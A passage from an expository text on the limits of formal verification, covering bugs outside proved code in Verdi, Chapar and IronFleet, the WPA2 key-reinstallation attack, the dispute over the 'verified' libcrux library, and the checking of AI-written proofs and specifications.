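Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's proofs covered only safety properties, which a server does not violate by stopping. One crash came from a function generated automatically from proved code. When one server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the available stack memory, which the proof did not model.

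Chapar's proof was correct, but it assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once. The servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages, and a repeated message could overwrite newer data with old data. The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in the model, and they suggested ways to provide them.

The missing requirement in the first row on specifications is that IronFleet must execute a repeated request only once. IronFleet's code recognised repeated requests and did this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the behaviour by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. In a bank's system, a repeated payment request would then lead to a second payment. IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not include the requirement, but they did not consider this a bug because they defined the property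 they had proved differently. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

That experiment is mutation testing applied to a proof. If the changed program still passes verification, the specification does not cover the behaviour that changed. Fonseca and colleagues automated the search by making random changes. Depending on the function, their tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to produce a change that disabled the duplicate check and passed verification.

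The faults in the tools could make a verification result meaningless. IronFleet's package contained incompatible libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool misread the error message, reported success and built the program, even if the program contained a plainly false assertion. A team can test for this by checking that the tools reject a false statement. Fonseca and colleagues collected such checks, along with tests of the connecting code, in a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

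### A proved handshake that attackers could exploit

WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi connections, had a security argument published in 2005, and devices that used it were certified. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt traffic. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains the attack and why the earlier analysis missed it.

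A client, such as a phone, and an access point agree on a key in four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The client picks its own random number, computes the session key from both numbers and a shared secret, and sends its number.
3. The access point computes the same key and sends a message that proves it, together with a key for broadcasts.
4. The client confirms and installs the session key, meaning that it starts to encrypt with it. The access point does the same when the confirmation arrives.

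For each packet, the encryption method combines the key with a packet number that counts up from zero. From these it computes a string of bits s, and it sends the message m as c = m ⊕ s, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If a device uses the same key and number for two messages, s is the same both times and cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can then compute the other.

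Messages get lost on radio links, so an access point that doesn't receive the fourth message as confirmation sends the third again. A client that had already installed the key then installed it a second time and reset the packet number to zero. An attacker only had to block the fourth message and wait for the access point to resend the third. Radio interference could also cause this without an attacker.

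The 2005 analysis established that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to. Both claims still hold, because the attack never reveals the key. The analysis did not cover when a device may install the key. Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications, each enough to hide the attack. The analysis left out the properties of the encryption method, modelled only one of the protocol's counters, and treated each exchange as a straight sequence of messages, without the repetitions that cause the reset. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes the handshake and the encryption of data as separate mechanisms. The encryption method had its own security proof, so the flaw arose between two parts that researchers had analysed separately.

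"No device encrypts two packets with the same key and packet number" is a safety property, and one test can refute it by sending the third handshake message twice and checking whether packet numbers repeat. As with chip-and-PIN cards, the weakness was in the standard, so a conforming device could have it. Vanhoef found it while rereading one operating system's code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies devices, then planned to have its certification laboratories test for the flaw.

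The repair was also difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a countermeasure, the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both. Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed model, with repeated messages, counters and a power-saving mode. They pessimistically assumed that an attacker learns the key if a device ever reuses a packet number. The attack appeared in the model without the countermeasures, so the model was detailed enough to contain the flaw. They then proved that, with two of the countermeasures in place, the keys stay secret and the two sides authenticate each other.

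They could neither prove nor disprove that an attacker can make a client reinstall the broadcast key. Their proof also covers only the design, not chips that implement it incorrectly. Some Wi-Fi chips, for example, kept sending data after a client had disconnected.

### A dispute over a verified cryptographic library

In 2026 a public dispute broke out over what "verified" means for libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without a proof. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a 32-bit message counter that could return to zero and make the library reuse numbers meant for a single message, much as the Wi-Fi clients did.

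After the first of these reports, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He writes that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unproved parts while large proved parts stayed free of them. His main example is HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux, which has about 135,000 lines generated from proved code and 1,800 lines of unproved supporting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often reported faults in the supporting code. He writes of libcrux that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

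Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". It reports three errors in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

One of them was in a function that expands a compressed d-bit number y. The standard defines the result as 3329 · y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division by 2^d, a program adds half of 2^d before dividing, but the specification added 1,664, which is the right constant for a different function. For d = 1 and y = 0, the correct result is 0, but the specification gives 832. The second error was a missing conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial.

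In both cases libcrux's code was correct and only the specification was wrong, so these two errors did not harm users. No proof could have succeeded, because the code and the specification disagreed, and trying to check one would have exposed the mistakes. But the developers had set the checker to accept the relevant modules without checking them. The third error, a lemma claiming that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, also went unchecked. By default, the build skipped the proofs of slow modules, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that included them, although the project's documentation listed the lemma's module as fully verified.

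Bhargavan's statement is therefore correct only if "verified code" excludes modules whose proofs nobody runs. He also writes that every change to the repository must pass verification again before the developers accept it, which is hard to reconcile with the skipped modules. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Symbolic Software sells audits and Cryspen sells expertise in verified software. Outsiders can check this part of the dispute because the code is public and no sound checker would accept the false lemma.

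In February, Cryspen (2026) published an advisory that lists fixes and credits Kobeissi with first reporting some of the problems. Its *Security Policy* commits Cryspen to publishing an advisory for every later release that fixes bugs, and describes libcrux as a pre-release. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted 16 vulnerabilities in six of Cryspen's projects. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

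### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, most software had no proof at all because proofs took too much work to write. Verdi, a prototype of the Raft protocol, has 54,000 lines including its proof, twice as many as LogCabin, an unverified implementation of the same protocol. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mainly to the need to write proofs by hand.

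Language models now write many of these proofs. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes coding agents as "unexpectedly good" at producing programs and proofs in languages designed for verification, where experts have long been scarce. In October, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) presented CoCo-Prover, an agent that decides which open step of a proof to work on next and how much effort to put into it. It had the best success rate on each of five sets of program-verification problems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and reached 100 percent on two of them.

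The price still matters, because a real program can require hundreds of proofs that depend on each other. An agent that proves 99 percent of 300 would leave three unfinished, and the program has no complete proof until somebody finishes them. In July 2026, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* called the cost of running existing proof agents prohibitively high and predicted that programs would cost more than the mathematical problems used to measure it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* adds that common benchmarks drawn from Coq, another proof language, contain almost no programs with several threads sharing memory, which are among the hardest to verify.

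If the proof checker is sound and the proof contains no skipped steps, an AI-written proof establishes its theorem as firmly as a human-written one. The theorem itself needs more attention, particularly if the same agent wrote both the proof and the specification.

Suppose an agent specifies the approval gate with the sentence "the gate executes an action only in the state Approved" and proves within minutes that the gate satisfies it. The specification is too weak, even though it sounds right, because the gate that never locks again and the gate that starts in Approved also satisfy it. The engineers can discover this by comparing the specification with the traces from their conformance suite. The specification permits two executions in the trace "approve, run, run", which the suite counts as a failure. They can also delete the line that relocks the gate, run the proof again, and see that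 it still succeeds.

The stronger rule that every execution needs a fresh approval excludes both faulty gates, but a gate that refuses every run also satisfies it. The specification therefore has to state when the gate must execute, as the suite does when it requires one execution for the trace "approve, run". A person has to decide whether a repeated message counts as a second approval, because neither the proof nor the existing tests can determine what the bank intended.
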